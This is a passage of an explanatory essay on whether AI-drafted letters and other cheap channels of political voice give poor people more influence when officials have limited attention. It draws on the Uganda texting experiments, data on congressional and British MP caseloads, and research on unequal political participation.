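# Does cheaper political voice give poor people more influence when officials' attention is limited?

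## What voice, attention and influence mean, and how the main channels work

Political voice is any message that tells an official what a person wants, such as a signature on a petition, a letter, a comment on a regulation, a complaint or a protest. The internet made such messages easy to send, and since late 2022 AI chatbots have made them easy to write. Officials' attention is the time and staff an office has to read, judge and act on messages, and it has not grown at the same pace. Whether people with low incomes gain or lose from this is disputed.

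Suppose a social housing tenant wants to complain about mould in a bedroom. A few years ago, a formal complaint could take an evening, and some tenants would have given up before working out which department to write to. Now the tenant can type three lines into a chatbot, get a fluent page within a minute, and send it to a councillor and a member of parliament (MP). The councillor and the MP have no more time than before. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, described a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales. Lilly (2026), in *Casework Crisis*, wrote that casework, or helping individuals with their own problems, is stopping British MPs from doing the rest of their job.

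The tenant's letter is voice. It becomes political influence only if officials make a decision they would not have made without it. A polite reply or a mention in a report does not count.

### From sending to influence

Several things have to happen for the tenant's letter to change a decision. The tenant has to know that a complaint is possible and whom to address, and then send the letter. The office has to receive it, but a web form can reject it, a spam filter can block it, and a British MP's office will usually set aside a message that gives no address in the constituency. Somebody then has to read it and understand what this tenant is asking for, rather than just file it under "housing" and paste in a standard paragraph. The reader has to believe that the mould exists and that the tenant minds as much as the letter suggests. Effort used to be evidence of how much people minded, because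 those who cared little seldom spent an evening on a complaint. Economists call such an act a costly signal. Finally, an official with the power to act has to decide differently.

The chances at each step multiply. In an invented example, 90 per cent of letters arrive, half of those are read properly, half of the letters read convince the reader, and one convinced reader in ten changes a decision, so about two letters in a hundred have influence. Doubling the number of letters doubles their influence only if the later percentages stay the same, and much of the dispute is about whether they do.

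Technology has mostly affected the first step. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses an older scheme from public administration to sort the burdens of dealing with government into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what the rules are and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the work of writing, filling in forms, gathering documents and meeting deadlines. Psychological costs are the strain of explaining the same case to one clerk after another. AI tools can in principle reduce all three. A chatbot can explain a regulation in plain language, draft legal text and remember the history of a case, and software that operates a browser could fill in the form and follow up on the reply.

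In practice, people use these tools mainly to write. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand on public services across 11 jurisdictions, each attributed to AI by an official or a reputable outside source. In 87 per cent of them, the surge was attributed to easily produced, legally polished text, and people did nearly everything else by hand. The collection cannot show that AI caused the surges. It may also overstate the share that comes from writing, since officials can spot chatbot prose more easily than a form that a chatbot filled in. But the pattern fits Davey's (2026) account in *The Slop Gap* of letters to MPs, which used to take time, effort and some knowledge of how government works.

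The internet had already made it easier to get messages to officials. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33 per cent, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. Reading messages has also become easier in some places. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments introduced their own AI tools, nearly all for one step in the process, such as gauging sentiment across a large batch of comments. It is harder to automate judging whether a claim is true and deciding what to do about it. A fluent message written by a chatbot doesn't help a caseworker tell whether a stranger's home really has mould, and it doesn't increase the repairs budget.

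### What officials owe in each channel

How far a message gets also depends on where the sender puts it, because officials have different duties in different channels.

An e-petition is a request to a parliament or government that people sign online. A British citizen or UK resident writes the request on the UK Parliament's site and finds five supporters. Staff check it against the rules, and it then stays open for six months. At 10,000 signatures, the government replies in writing. At 100,000, a committee of MPs considers it for debate but can refuse, for instance if MPs have debated the subject recently. The debate does not bind ministers. In Germany, the constitution gives everyone a right to petition, and the Bundestag's petitions committee has to examine and answer a request however few people have signed it. Both countries require only a response, and officials learn from the signatures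 how many people agree but almost nothing about why.

American federal agencies make many of their regulations through notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anybody, often for 30 or 60 days, considers them, and publishes the final rule with an explanation. Courts require the agency to respond to significant comments, and a judge can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Whether a comment is significant depends on its content rather than how many people send it, so an agency may have to write several pages in response to one engineer's letter identifying an error in the cost estimate, but only a paragraph in response to 50,000 identical emails.

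Those emails would be typical of a mass comment campaign, in which a group organises its supporters to send identical or nearly identical comments. The supporters are real, and the organiser is often easy to identify. Astroturfing can look the same to the agency, but a hidden sponsor pays for or runs the campaign and makes it look like spontaneous public support, sometimes using the names of people who never agreed to take part. Sponsors can do this with letters and petitions as well as comments on regulations.

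Of the main channels, letters and emails to representatives place the weakest formal duty on officials. No general law in Britain or the United States requires an MP or a member of Congress to answer a constituent or to agree with them. They answer because they want votes, because custom expects it, and often because they want to help. What they can do depends on whether the message is casework, which asks for help with a particular problem, or campaigning, which asks them to take a position on a policy. The charity mySociety, whose website WriteToThem passes messages from people across the UK to their representatives, sorted 5,400 messages from the third quarter of 2025 into these categories. In mySociety's *New report*, casework was more common in messages to local councillors, while campaigning dominated messages to MPs. Success means something different for each. If the MP's office rings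 the landlord and the landlord treats the wall, an official decision has changed for one household, but housing policy has not changed.

Complaints that each require an individual answer put the heaviest load on an office. In England, the Housing Ombudsman's code gives a social landlord five working days to acknowledge a tenant's complaint and normally ten more to reply. A tenant unhappy with the reply can ask for a second review and then go to the ombudsman, who can order repairs or compensation. A minister can answer 100,000 signatories with one statement, but a landlord has to deal with each tenant's complaint separately. Individual handling protects a tenant who complains alone, but it also makes the channel easier to overload. Schmitz and colleagues found the more severe surges in services where a successful submission is worth money to the claimant, or where each submission sets off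 work that the law requires.

Courts have the strictest duty, because a judge must rule on any appeal that is properly before the court. Two social housing tenants in their 70s who could not afford lawyers used AI legal software and won an appeal against their housing association, according to Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order*. An equally well-written letter to a councillor may have no such effect, because the councillor does not have to rule on it.

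### Why influence is hard to measure

If 1,000 people write to a council against closing a library and the library stays open, the letters may not be the reason. The councillors may have meant to keep it all along, or the local newspaper may have frightened them. Campaigners also tend to pick fights they think they can win, which makes letters look more powerful than they are, though people sometimes write because a decision is already going against them, which makes letters look weaker.

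Estimating the influence of messages to officials requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without them. If seven in ten libraries with letter campaigns survive, and six in ten similar libraries survive without one, the letters saved about one library in ten. But it is hard to find libraries that are similar enough to compare. The best solution is to choose at random which officials receive messages, but researchers can seldom do that for important decisions.

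Many studies therefore measure responsiveness, which is how far officials' replies or decisions follow what people ask for. This is easier to measure, especially for replies, which are much simpler to count than decisions. A reply shows that a person or a piece of software processed the message. But a tenant can get a prompt, courteous reply that changes nothing, and an official can change a decision without writing back. Rich and poor people who get replies at the same rate may therefore still have very different amounts of influence.

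### Whose preferences US policy follows

Another approach compares policy with opinion polls instead of studying messages. Martin Gilens, an American political scientist, did this for *Affluence and Influence* (2012). He gathered about 1,800 survey questions on proposed changes to US policy, mostly from 1981 to 2002, estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether each change happened within four years. Where the groups clearly disagreed, policy followed the 90th percentile, and the views of the other two groups had no detectable effect. In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page put average citizens, the affluent and organised interest groups into one statistical model and found that average citizens had almost no separate influence. Most research elsewhere has similar findings. In *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political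 Responsiveness?*, a review from the Oxford project WEALTHPOL, a majority of 25 studies find that responsiveness rises with income, though results vary a good deal and a few studies find the opposite. Persson and Sundell (2024), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, compared about 3,000 policies across a broader group of countries and concluded that the rich have a slight advantage.

Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. Peter Enns pointed out in 2015 that two groups can support policies at different rates and still rank them in the same order. If 60 per cent of the rich want more school funding and 40 per cent want a higher minimum wage, while the middle back the same policies at 72 and 52 per cent, a politician who listens only to the rich will still put schools first, and the middle will get their first choice by coincidence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien,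 in *When do the Rich Win?*, went back to Gilens's data and found that majorities of the rich and the middle agreed on 1,594 of 1,779 policies, or 89.6 per cent. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87, a split that chance could easily produce. The rich did better at getting new policies adopted, though. They got 37 per cent of the changes that they favoured and the middle opposed, while the middle got 26 per cent of the changes that they favoured and the rich opposed. The poor fared worst. Of 70 changes that only the poor supported, 13 passed, which is no better than the rate for changes that no group supported. Of the 381 adopted changes that the poor favoured, 352 also had majority support in both other groups. The dispute is therefore mainly about the middle, since neither side's figures show the poor having much influence of their own.

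### How studies identify the poor

This debate concerns opinions in polls, and it leaves open why richer people get more of what they want. *Poor choices?* (2025), which looks for an explanation in the votes of nearly 300,000 survey respondents, describes the mechanisms as still unclear. One possible explanation is unequal voice between elections. To test it, researchers need to know the incomes of the people who send messages to officials. Pollsters often ask about income, but petition sites, agencies and MPs' offices generally do not, so many studies of voice use a stand-in for income.

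Education is an imperfect measure of poverty, although it is easy to ask about and people report it reliably. A care worker with a degree can be poorer than a plumber without one. Education also goes with skill at official prose, so a finding that less educated people gain from AI writing help may reflect differences in writing skill and show very little about whether poor people gain. Occupation is closer to earnings, but it misses what a partner earns and leaves out people without a job, including many of the poorest, such as full-time carers and people too ill to work. Even income, where researchers have it, can mislead, because a single year's figure can put a retired homeowner with savings in the same group as a family in debt.

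Researchers can measure area deprivation from a postcode alone, so it suits a service like WriteToThem. mySociety used this measure and found that campaigning messages were concentrated in less deprived areas and casework was spread more evenly, though it cautioned that its messages may not be representative. But a person who writes from a poor area may not be poor. For example, if a neighbourhood has 600 better-off residents and 400 poor ones, and 5 per cent of the better-off and 1 per cent of the poor write to their MP, the MP gets 34 letters, four of them from poor people. A researcher with only the postcodes would attribute all 34 to a deprived area and miss most of the inequality. The researcher would also miss poor people who live in prosperous districts.

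Being a tenant is an even less reliable sign of poverty. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a south London man who was paying about $3,400 a month for a one-bedroom flat. He had AI draft his challenge to a rent increase, and his rent ended up lower than before.

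## The case that cheaper voice makes influence more equal

If policy seldom follows poor people's wishes because officials seldom hear from them, making it easier to speak up should help. This argument assumes that political participation takes time, money and skill, and that poor people have less of these than richer people do. It also assumes that more poor people will participate when doing so requires less of them, and that officials respond to the people they hear from.

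The strongest form of the argument also requires poor people to send a larger share of the messages, not just more of them. Suppose an office gets 90 letters from better-off people and 10 from poor people. If a new technology leads both groups to write twice as often, the office gets 180 and 20, and poor people still send one letter in ten. For their share to rise, the technology has to increase poor people's letters by a larger percentage than everyone else's.

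### Why poor people speak less

The account of costs comes from the American political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady. Researchers had long known that people of higher socioeconomic status (SES), which combines education and income, were more active in politics. *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) explained this with a "resource model", in which political activity depends on time, money and civic skills. Civic skills are communication and organising skills, such as the ability to write a persuasive letter or run a meeting. People start learning them early in life and then practise them at work, in associations and in places of worship. Different activities need different resources, so giving to a campaign favours the rich more than voting does.

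The same three researchers tested these ideas in their book *Voice and Equality* (1995), for which they screened more than 15,000 Americans and interviewed 2,517 of them in depth. They later summarised the results in an article for The American Prospect. People with family incomes under $15,000 were 19 per cent of the sample but made 12 per cent of the contacts with officials and gave 2 per cent of the campaign money. The 3 per cent with incomes above $125,000 made 6 per cent of the contacts and gave 35 per cent of the money.

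However, free time had no relation to income. Jobs, working spouses and young children take up time for rich and poor people alike, and among campaign volunteers the poorest group gave four more hours a week than the richest. Poor people lacked money and skill, so there is no obvious reason why a technology that only saves time would help them more than anyone else.

The researchers also used the survey to compare a disadvantaged group, with no education beyond high school and family incomes below $20,000, with an advantaged group who had been to college and had incomes above $50,000. The disadvantaged sent less than a quarter as many political messages per person, but they were more than twice as likely to raise poverty, jobs, housing or health. None of the disadvantaged who took a position on policy in these areas wanted the government to do less, while the advantaged were divided. Because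 the advantaged were so much more active, officials received more messages from them asking for cuts to social programmes than messages from the disadvantaged asking for more generous ones. If the disadvantaged had written as often as the advantaged, their requests for more generous programmes could well have outnumbered the requests for cuts.

More recent research also supports the link between resources and participation. American women used to be less active in politics than men, but Shames, Morell and colleagues (2025), in *What's Happened to the Gender Gap in Political Activity?*, found that they have caught up in campaign work and at times voted at higher rates, though they still lag in donations. The researchers expected the growing number of women in politics to be part of the explanation, but found evidence for women's gains in education and income instead. This fits the resource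 model, but these women had gained resources, whereas cheaper voice makes one activity easier without changing people's incomes or education.

### From cheaper sending to easier writing

Evidence from the early internet suggests that making political voice cheaper is not enough to make it more equal. *Weapon of the Strong?* (Schlozman, Verba and Brady, 2010) analysed a representative survey of Americans from August 2008, when anyone with an internet connection could email an official or sign a web petition for almost nothing. Contacting officials and signing petitions were as unequal by socioeconomic status online as offline, even among people who had internet access. *Unequal Political Voice in the New American Gilded Age*, an essay by the same three researchers for the Social Science Research Council, compared surveys from 1960, 1967, 1990 and 2008. In every survey, political activity rose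 steeply from the fifth of people with the lowest socioeconomic status to the fifth with the highest.

A supporter of the equalising view can reply that the internet made letters cheaper to send but no easier to write. In 2008 a tenant with mould in the bedroom could email a councillor, but had to write the complaint without AI help. AI now supplies the writing skill. If poor people are short of civic skills like this one, AI should help them more than it helps a graduate who could already write a good letter. There is also some evidence that AI help improves the outcomes of complaints.

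AI's help with writing is the best reason to expect it to succeed where email did not, but the 2008 survey also counts against this argument. Signing a petition takes almost no writing, yet it was as unequal as the other political activities in the survey. Some people had presumably not heard of the petition or did not think signing would achieve anything, and help with writing would not solve either problem.

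### Texting members of parliament in Uganda

An experiment that charges people different prices at random can separate the cost of voice from other differences between rich and poor people more easily than a survey can. Grossman, Humphreys and Sacramone-Lutz (2014) ran one in Uganda and reported it in *I wld like u WMP to extend electricity 2 our village*. The title is from a text message to one of the country's woman MPs (WMPs), who hold seats reserved for women.

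A few months after Uganda's 2011 election, interviewers visited villages in every parliamentary constituency. They offered 3,790 people the chance to text their new MP and gave them a flyer explaining how. A third could text at the normal price of 100 shillings (about five US cents), a third at half price and a third for free. The normal price was small but not trivial, at about 1.2 per cent of an average day's income, or enough to buy a pack of gum. The researchers passed the messages on to the MPs.

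In all, 173 people, about 4.5 per cent, sent an identifiable message. Grossman and colleagues compared them with the 4.5 per cent of people who were most active in older ways, such as going to rallies, joining a party or talking to the MP in person. Their index of marginalisation combined poverty, sex, remoteness and whether a person shared the MP's ethnicity. Marginalised people made up 54 per cent of the texters but only 38 per cent of the most active. Poorer villagers, women and people in remote places, each measured separately, also made up a larger share of the texters than of the most active.

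The size of this gap depends on the comparison group. The researchers had originally planned to compare the texters with the more active half of the population instead of the top 4.5 per cent. The texters were still more marginalised than that half, but the difference was smaller and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

The effect of price was less encouraging for the equalising view:

| Price of a text | People offered it | Senders | Share who sent one | Marginalised share of senders |
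|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 shillings | 1,268 | 52 | 4.1% | 56% |
| 50 shillings | 1,267 | 48 | 3.8% | 56% |
| Free | 1,255 | 73 | 5.8% | 51% |

Halving the price of a text had no effect. Making texts free raised the number of senders by about 42 per cent compared with the full price, but it drew in better-placed people at least as much as marginalised ones. Marginalised senders rose from 29 to 37 and the others from 23 to 36. With so few senders, the drop in the marginalised share could easily be chance, and the experiment could have missed a modest shift in either direction. But the results don't support the idea that a lower price brings in the poor disproportionately. In an earlier pilot survey, poorer Ugandans had said that price would matter more to them than to others, but it did not when real money was involved. The researchers suggest this may be because well-connected people can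 reach their MP in other ways and stop texting if they have to pay, while people with no other route pay.

The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on which obstacle is removed. Seeing an MP in Uganda often means a trip to an office or a meeting outside the village, which is harder for people who are poor or live far away, and for women, who travel less. Texting spared them the trip. The five-cent fee was a small obstacle for everyone, so removing it brought in all sorts of people. On this reading, the effect of AI could be more like that of sparing people the trip than of waiving the fee, because official prose is also much harder for some people than for others. The experiment did not test this, since the texters still had to write their own messages.

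### When parliament ran the service itself

In 2011, an interviewer had invited the villagers in person to text. Uganda's parliament later set up a national service called uSpeak, with help from the National Democratic Institute, a non-governmental organisation. Grossman, Humphreys and Sacramone-Lutz studied its first six months in *Information Technology and Political Engagement* (2020). A public lottery chose participants from 186 MPs who had volunteered, and more than 100 constituencies got the service. Local radio stations advertised it twice a day in 19 languages, to an area with about ten million voters. Texts were free for three of the six months and full price for the other three, in an order that varied randomly between constituencies.

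Only 1,946 messages arrived, or about one a month for every 30,000 voters. Making texts free had no detectable effect, and the largest effect consistent with the data was less than one extra message per constituency per month. The users were richer, better educated and far more often male than those who texted in the first experiment. Nearly half of their messages were about personal matters, compared with at most a tenth in that experiment. Parliament eventually phased out the texting service.

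Grossman and colleagues then looked for the reason for the drop. The choice of constituencies did not explain it, because people in the same places had texted at normal rates in the first experiment. People also did not seem to be leaving the texting to others, since radio advertisements that mentioned other users' messages made no difference. Poor advertising explains part of the drop. About a year after the campaign, 24 per cent of people in constituencies with uSpeak said they had heard of it, but so did 17 per cent in constituencies without it, and hardly anyone remembered the number to text. But the researchers estimated that even among people the advertising reached, only about 0.2 per cent sent a message, compared with about 5 per cent in the first experiment.

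Personal invitations also seem to matter. In a third experiment, in the district of Arua, the researchers worked with a different service that connected residents with local officials. Before the service asked registered users to answer a poll, some of them, chosen at random, got text messages saying that their views were important. The messages raised the response rate by about two percentage points, from 9.4 per cent. They worked equally well on men and women, so the invitation does not explain why uSpeak's users were overwhelmingly male.

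The remaining explanation is that people did not expect an answer, and they were mostly right. Only 9 per cent of uSpeak's users said they had ever heard back from their MP. In 44 constituencies, almost half the total, no user had. Login records showed that most MPs had read few or none of their messages. When the researchers asked a wider sample why people might not text an MP, close to half said they would not expect a response, and about a quarter were afraid of repercussions. Constituencies where MPs replied more often also sent more messages. Replies may encourage people to write, or MPs with more messages may have had more reason to log in.

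The second experiment is probably the better guide to what AI tools will do for poor people, because a chatbot will help anyone who asks for a letter, but nobody comes to the door to suggest writing one. The uSpeak results also show that the argument's premises depend on one another. If officials ignore the messages they receive, people learn not to send them, even when sending them costs less.

### Whether officials heed what they hear

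In their article for The American Prospect, Verba, Schlozman and Brady wrote that "what public officials hear influences what they do." They did not test this, but they argued that officials learn from messages what people need, and that many messages on one subject make officials aware that ignoring it could lose them votes. They observed that during the 1996 US election campaign, candidates were careful not to threaten pensioners or veterans, who would have protested loudly, and said little about people on welfare, who rarely took part in politics.

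When Uganda's parliament gave some MPs a system that delivered constituents' requests directly, sorted by subject, most of them barely looked at it. MPs had seemed likely to act differently if they knew more, because in a survey for the first experiment, more than a third said they usually did not know enough about what their constituents wanted when they voted on a bill. But the MPs with the system received fewer than 20 messages each on average over six months, which gave them little reason to log in. More messages might have got more of their attention, or they might have ignored the extra messages too.

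The argument depends most on the premise that hearing from people leads officials to act on what they say. Even if poor people sent as many messages per head as the rich, they would gain no influence over officials who did not act on those messages. The Ugandan experiments give this premise little support, because they recorded who wrote and, in the second experiment, who got a reply, but not whether any MP decided differently because of a message.

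## The case that scarce attention cancels the gain

Most of Uganda's MPs barely looked at the few messages they received. But even an official who wants to read everything has limited time. If writing gets easier for everybody, officials will have more messages to read in that time, and poor people may get no more attention than before.

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, set out the underlying idea in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, he argued, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." He compared this to his neighbours' pet rabbits, which bred, and pointed out that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Most of the burden of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon suggested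 that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them once they counted the time they spent reading it.

A chatbot saves a tenant an evening by writing a complaint about a mouldy bedroom, but the caseworker who receives it may spend longer reading, because the chatbot has turned the tenant's three typed lines into a full page. Herbert Simon thought that a new computer or department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out, and a chatbot that writes letters puts out more than it takes in.

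### How poor people can send more and be heard less

Take an office that receives more messages than it can read. If it can read A messages and picks them at random, the number it can expect to read from any group is A times that group's share of all the messages. If the office is likelier to pick some messages than others, each one counts in proportion to its chances. With two groups, poor people and everyone else, the rule is roughly:

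poor people's messages read = A × (w × P) / (w × P + R)

P is the number of messages from poor people, and R is the number from everyone else. The weight w is the chance that the office picks a poor person's message, divided by the chance that it picks anyone else's. It is 1 if the office treats the messages alike and 0.5 if a poor person's message is half as likely to be picked.

In an invented example, an office reads 100 messages a month. It used to receive 200, of which 40 came from poor people, so it read 20 of theirs. Now it receives 2,000, of which 300 come from poor people. Their share has fallen from 20 to 15 per cent, so the office reads 15 of their messages. Poor people send over seven times as many messages as before, but the office reads fewer of them because everyone else sends more than ten times as many. The chance that any one message is read has fallen from 1 in 2 to 1 in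 20, whoever sent it.

The office would again read 20 of poor people's messages if they sent 425 instead of 300, increasing their messages as fast as everyone else. If they still sent 300, the office would have to read about 133 messages a month in total, or be 1.4 times as likely to pick their messages as other people's. Beyond any of these thresholds, it would read more of their messages than it did at the start. But if they sent 300 and the office were half as likely to pick their messages as other people's, it would read only eight of theirs.

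The rule suits casework better than campaigning, because staff have to read a complaint about a damp wall to deal with it, but they can count 2,000 emails for and against a bill without studying each one. Poor people's share of the messages still matters in a count, however, and in the example that share has fallen.

### More mail for about the same number of staff

Congress received about 200 million letters and emails in 2004, four times as many as in 1995, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*. The foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, attributed the entire increase to the internet.

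The House of Representatives has limited each member to 18 permanent full-time staff since 1975, and staffing has hardly changed. Petersen's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (2023) uses House telephone directories to estimate that members' offices had 6,556 staff in 1977 and 6,680 in 2023, or about 15 per office in both years. In 2004 they had about 7,060 staff, and the House received 109 million letters and emails. That is roughly 15,500 messages per employee, or 60 every working day, and many of those employees had other jobs to do. These figures exclude phone calls, which Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, put at more than 81 million a year for Congress as a whole in testimony for the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026).

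Nobody collects national figures on the emails and cases British MPs receive, so the evidence comes from individual offices. One staffer told Lilly that their office received around 1,000 emails a month in the late 2010s, and that the MP they work for now receives up to double that. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, opened about 40 cases a month in 2017 and now opens 150. Stephen Morgan, who represents Portsmouth South, reported handling 11,000 cases in 2025.

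In PoliticsHome's *MPs need more expert caseworkers to meet rising demands*, the Labour MP Terry Jermy writes that an MP received 12 to 15 letters a week in the 1950s and 1960s, while most MPs now get well over 200 emails a day. He gives no source for either figure, and 200 a day would be more than 4,000 a month, at least twice what Lilly's staffer described. The offices may be counting different things, such as all incoming email in one and only constituents' messages in the other. All these accounts describe a growing load, but they don't establish how much it has grown.

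The ease of writing only partly explains the extra messages. Lilly also blames declining public services, the pandemic and confusion about which part of government does what. Roll Call's *Casework strained to a breaking point, report says* (2026) covers a report by the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that works with legislatures. The report found US congressional casework close to a "boiling point", partly because understaffed federal agencies were creating more of it. If people write because an agency has mishandled their benefits, many of the extra messages may come from people with low incomes, and their share of the mail could rise.

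### Which messages get picked

When offices choose which messages to heed, they may favour organised groups. A busy aide finds it easier to trust a trade association or union after years of dealing with it than to trust a stranger. When congressional staff have heard little about a bill, they also often ring the groups it would affect, such as large local employers, to ask what they think. They are unlikely to ring a poor person who belongs to no organisation.

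Organisations also influence who writes to officials. An organiser who wants many messages quickly has good reason to start with the people who responded last time. The Congressional Management Foundation reported that people who write to or call their elected officials are about six times as likely as the general public to belong to a group trying to influence policy, and four times as likely to work for a political party. In Uganda, people texted their MP far more often when somebody had invited them in person. If invitations matter as much elsewhere, making it easier to write should add the most messages from people whom organisations already contact.

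A planning dispute in Australia shows how quickly an organised group can take up officials' time. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) reports that until May 2026, the City of Sydney had never received more than 800 submissions on a development application. When a go-kart track's lease came under threat, its operators appealed for help on social media, and supporters used AI to help write 3,682 submissions, almost all on the track's side. The operator boasted that council staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. That seems too long for reading alone, since one person could finish in about 24 hours at an ordinary pace, but staff also have to log and assess each submission. The supporters may have been rich or poor, but their advantage was an organiser with a following, which a tenant with a damp bedroom usually lacks.

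Other people may respond by giving up. Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, told the Committee on House Administration about a survey of 1,000 citizens, of whom at most one in five had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. Most were frustrated rather than apathetic. They believed that Congress listened only to organised interests and party activists, so they saw no point in writing. Neblo argued that when they withdraw, only those interests and activists are left telling Congress what they want. His account concerns average citizens rather than the poor, but many Ugandans gave a similar reason for not texting their MPs.

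Some of the ways congressional offices choose which messages to give attention to put organised groups at a disadvantage. In 2005, the Congressional Management Foundation surveyed and interviewed more than 300 congressional staff. Of those surveyed, 44 per cent said individually written letters would have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member, but only 3 per cent said so of identical form letters. Offices can also limit their replies to people who write constantly. The foundation's *Summary of Constituent Correspondence Tactics* describes offices that answer each constituent no more than once a month, or only once on each issue. One office estimated that such limits had cut its replies by 45 per cent.

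Lilly found that British MPs' offices generally deal first with people who need specific and sometimes urgent help. This probably favours poor people when they write about their own problems, since mySociety found that casework was spread more evenly across richer and poorer areas than campaigning was. But a poor person who writes about housing policy has to wait until after the casework, like other campaigners.

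### Who spoke and who had an audience on the early web

Whether the poor lose ground, as in the example, depends largely on whether their share of the messages falls. In *Weapon of the Strong?*, Schlozman and colleagues used a 2008 survey and found that internet users' political activity was as unequal online as offline. This gives some indication of what happened when email and web petitions arrived. If the number of messages was also as unequal online as offline, poor people's share would have stayed about the same. In the example, the office would still read 20 of their messages, so they would have neither gained nor lost from the internet. Their share may have fallen a little, because poorer Americans were less likely to be online. The survey can't settle this because it recorded who took part, not how many messages each person sent.

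Political donations followed a similar pattern. Although campaigns were famous for raising small sums online, donations of $50 or less made up 38 per cent of online donations and 39 per cent of offline ones. People who gave small amounts online were also "somewhat better off", so Schlozman and colleagues concluded that the internet may have brought in more small donors but not less affluent ones.

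In *The Internet and Civic Engagement*, Smith, Schlozman and colleagues (2009) used the same survey of 2,251 adults and found that 19 per cent of internet users had posted political material or used a social networking site for politics. These activities depended less on income and education than emailing an official did, mainly because of age. Among internet users, 37 per cent of those under 30 took part, compared with 10 per cent of those over 65, and many of the youngest adults had low incomes because they were still students. Within age groups, the link with income and education mostly returned, though it was somewhat weaker than for other online political activities. Students' low incomes are often temporary, so young people's activity is weak evidence about people who stay poor.

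People who post their opinions in public also need readers. The American political scientist Matthew Hindman, in *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), studied the links among nearly three million web pages and how people searched for political information. Hundreds of thousands of Americans blogged about politics, but blogs received a tiny share of web traffic, and most of their readers went to a handful of highly educated professionals. According to The New Atlantis' *The True Face of Digital Democracy*, Hindman also had records of web use from nearly 10 million US households, which showed that a few sites received most of the traffic. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Digital Delusion*, he said that people with advanced degrees from elite universities dominated the top 30 blogs. By comparison, only about a third of newspaper opinion columnists had an advanced degree. He told Harvard's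 Shorenstein Center (2010) that political voice was far more unequal online than in traditional politics.

Hindman's evidence applies only indirectly to letters to officials. Web users can ignore any blog, whereas a representative's office at least has to open its mail, so attention to letters is probably less concentrated. His findings apply more directly to campaigners who need a public following before officials will notice them, as the go-kart track did. Hindman's book and the 2008 survey predate AI writing tools, so neither can show whether AI has changed poor people's share.

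### Whether attention can grow

The office in the example always reads 100 messages, but real offices can expand. Jermy writes that the number of staff employed by British MPs rose by 78 per cent between 1999 and 2021. In the US House, where staff numbers were flat, members shifted money within their staff budgets instead. According to LegBranch's *Legislative staff are spending an increasing amount of time on constituent services*, the median office's spending on constituent-service staff rose by 67 per cent after inflation between 1994 and 2009. The combined share of the staff budget spent on constituent-service and communications staff rose from 33 to 47 per cent.

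This seems to have let officials keep replying. Smith and colleagues found that in the 2008 survey, 64 per cent of people who had emailed a government official said they got a response, compared with 67 per cent of those who had phoned, written on paper or gone in person. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a flood of email leaves most people unheard, although the survey covered state and local officials as well as Congress, and getting a reply does not mean that a person influenced the official.

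The time that offices spent on extra mail had to come from other work. Around 2008, the median House member had only three full-time policy staff in the personal office, and legislative aides often helped with the mail. An office with so few policy staff may rely more on outside groups for facts and draft amendments. Moving staff from policy to mail could then give organised interests more influence over legislation, even as more constituents get answers.

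Hiring more staff would avoid that trade-off, and there is some evidence that it would help constituents. Devin Judge-Lord, Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer classified more than 511,000 requests that members of Congress made to federal agencies between 2007 and 2020. Over 80 per cent were on behalf of constituents, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Experienced members of Congress and larger staffs improve constituent services* (2026). Long-serving members did more than newcomers, both on policy and for constituents. The researchers think extra staff are a likely reason, since committee chairs get more of them. But chairs also gain power over the agenda, which may make agencies quicker to help them, so the researchers can't isolate the effect of staff.

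Software may also help offices do more with the staff they already have. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Ward, 2025) describes a pilot in 14 House offices that uses AI to sort casework by agency and type of problem, so that staff can spot trends.

Public pressure can win attention too, at least for a while. In early 2025, as President Trump and Elon Musk moved to shrink the federal government, senators reported 1,600 calls a minute instead of the usual 40, according to CBS News. Congressman Tom Suozzi said he got a daily count of calls to his office and knew which issues worried people. Members said casework did not suffer, because different staff usually handled it. But PBS's *Senate offices receive unusually high volume of calls in Trump's first weeks* (2025) reports that many callers to the Senate got a busy signal or a full voicemail box. When lines are that busy, the people who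 get through are often those who can keep redialling during office hours, which is hard for a warehouse worker on shift.

How much the poor gain from extra attention depends on what they are writing about. If the office in the example read 200 messages instead of 100, it would read 30 from poor people, more than the 20 it read before the flood. This would help with casework, because each letter read might get somebody's wall repaired. But when officials are weighing support for a policy, they compare one side with the other, and poor people's messages would still be 15 per cent of what they read.

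## The case that cheap messages destroy a signal the poor relied on

The effort of writing to an official can signal how much the sender minds about a problem. A tenant who gave up an evening to write after a ten-hour shift probably minded more about mould than a retired solicitor who quickly wrote a letter before lunch. Once a chatbot can write both letters in a minute, a councillor can infer much less from either. Making messages easier to write could then harm poor people even if they send more of them and officials read every one.

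This argument assumes that officials used to give poor people's messages extra weight because they were hard to send. The best evidence for that comes from research on protest.

### What a leader can learn from a crowd

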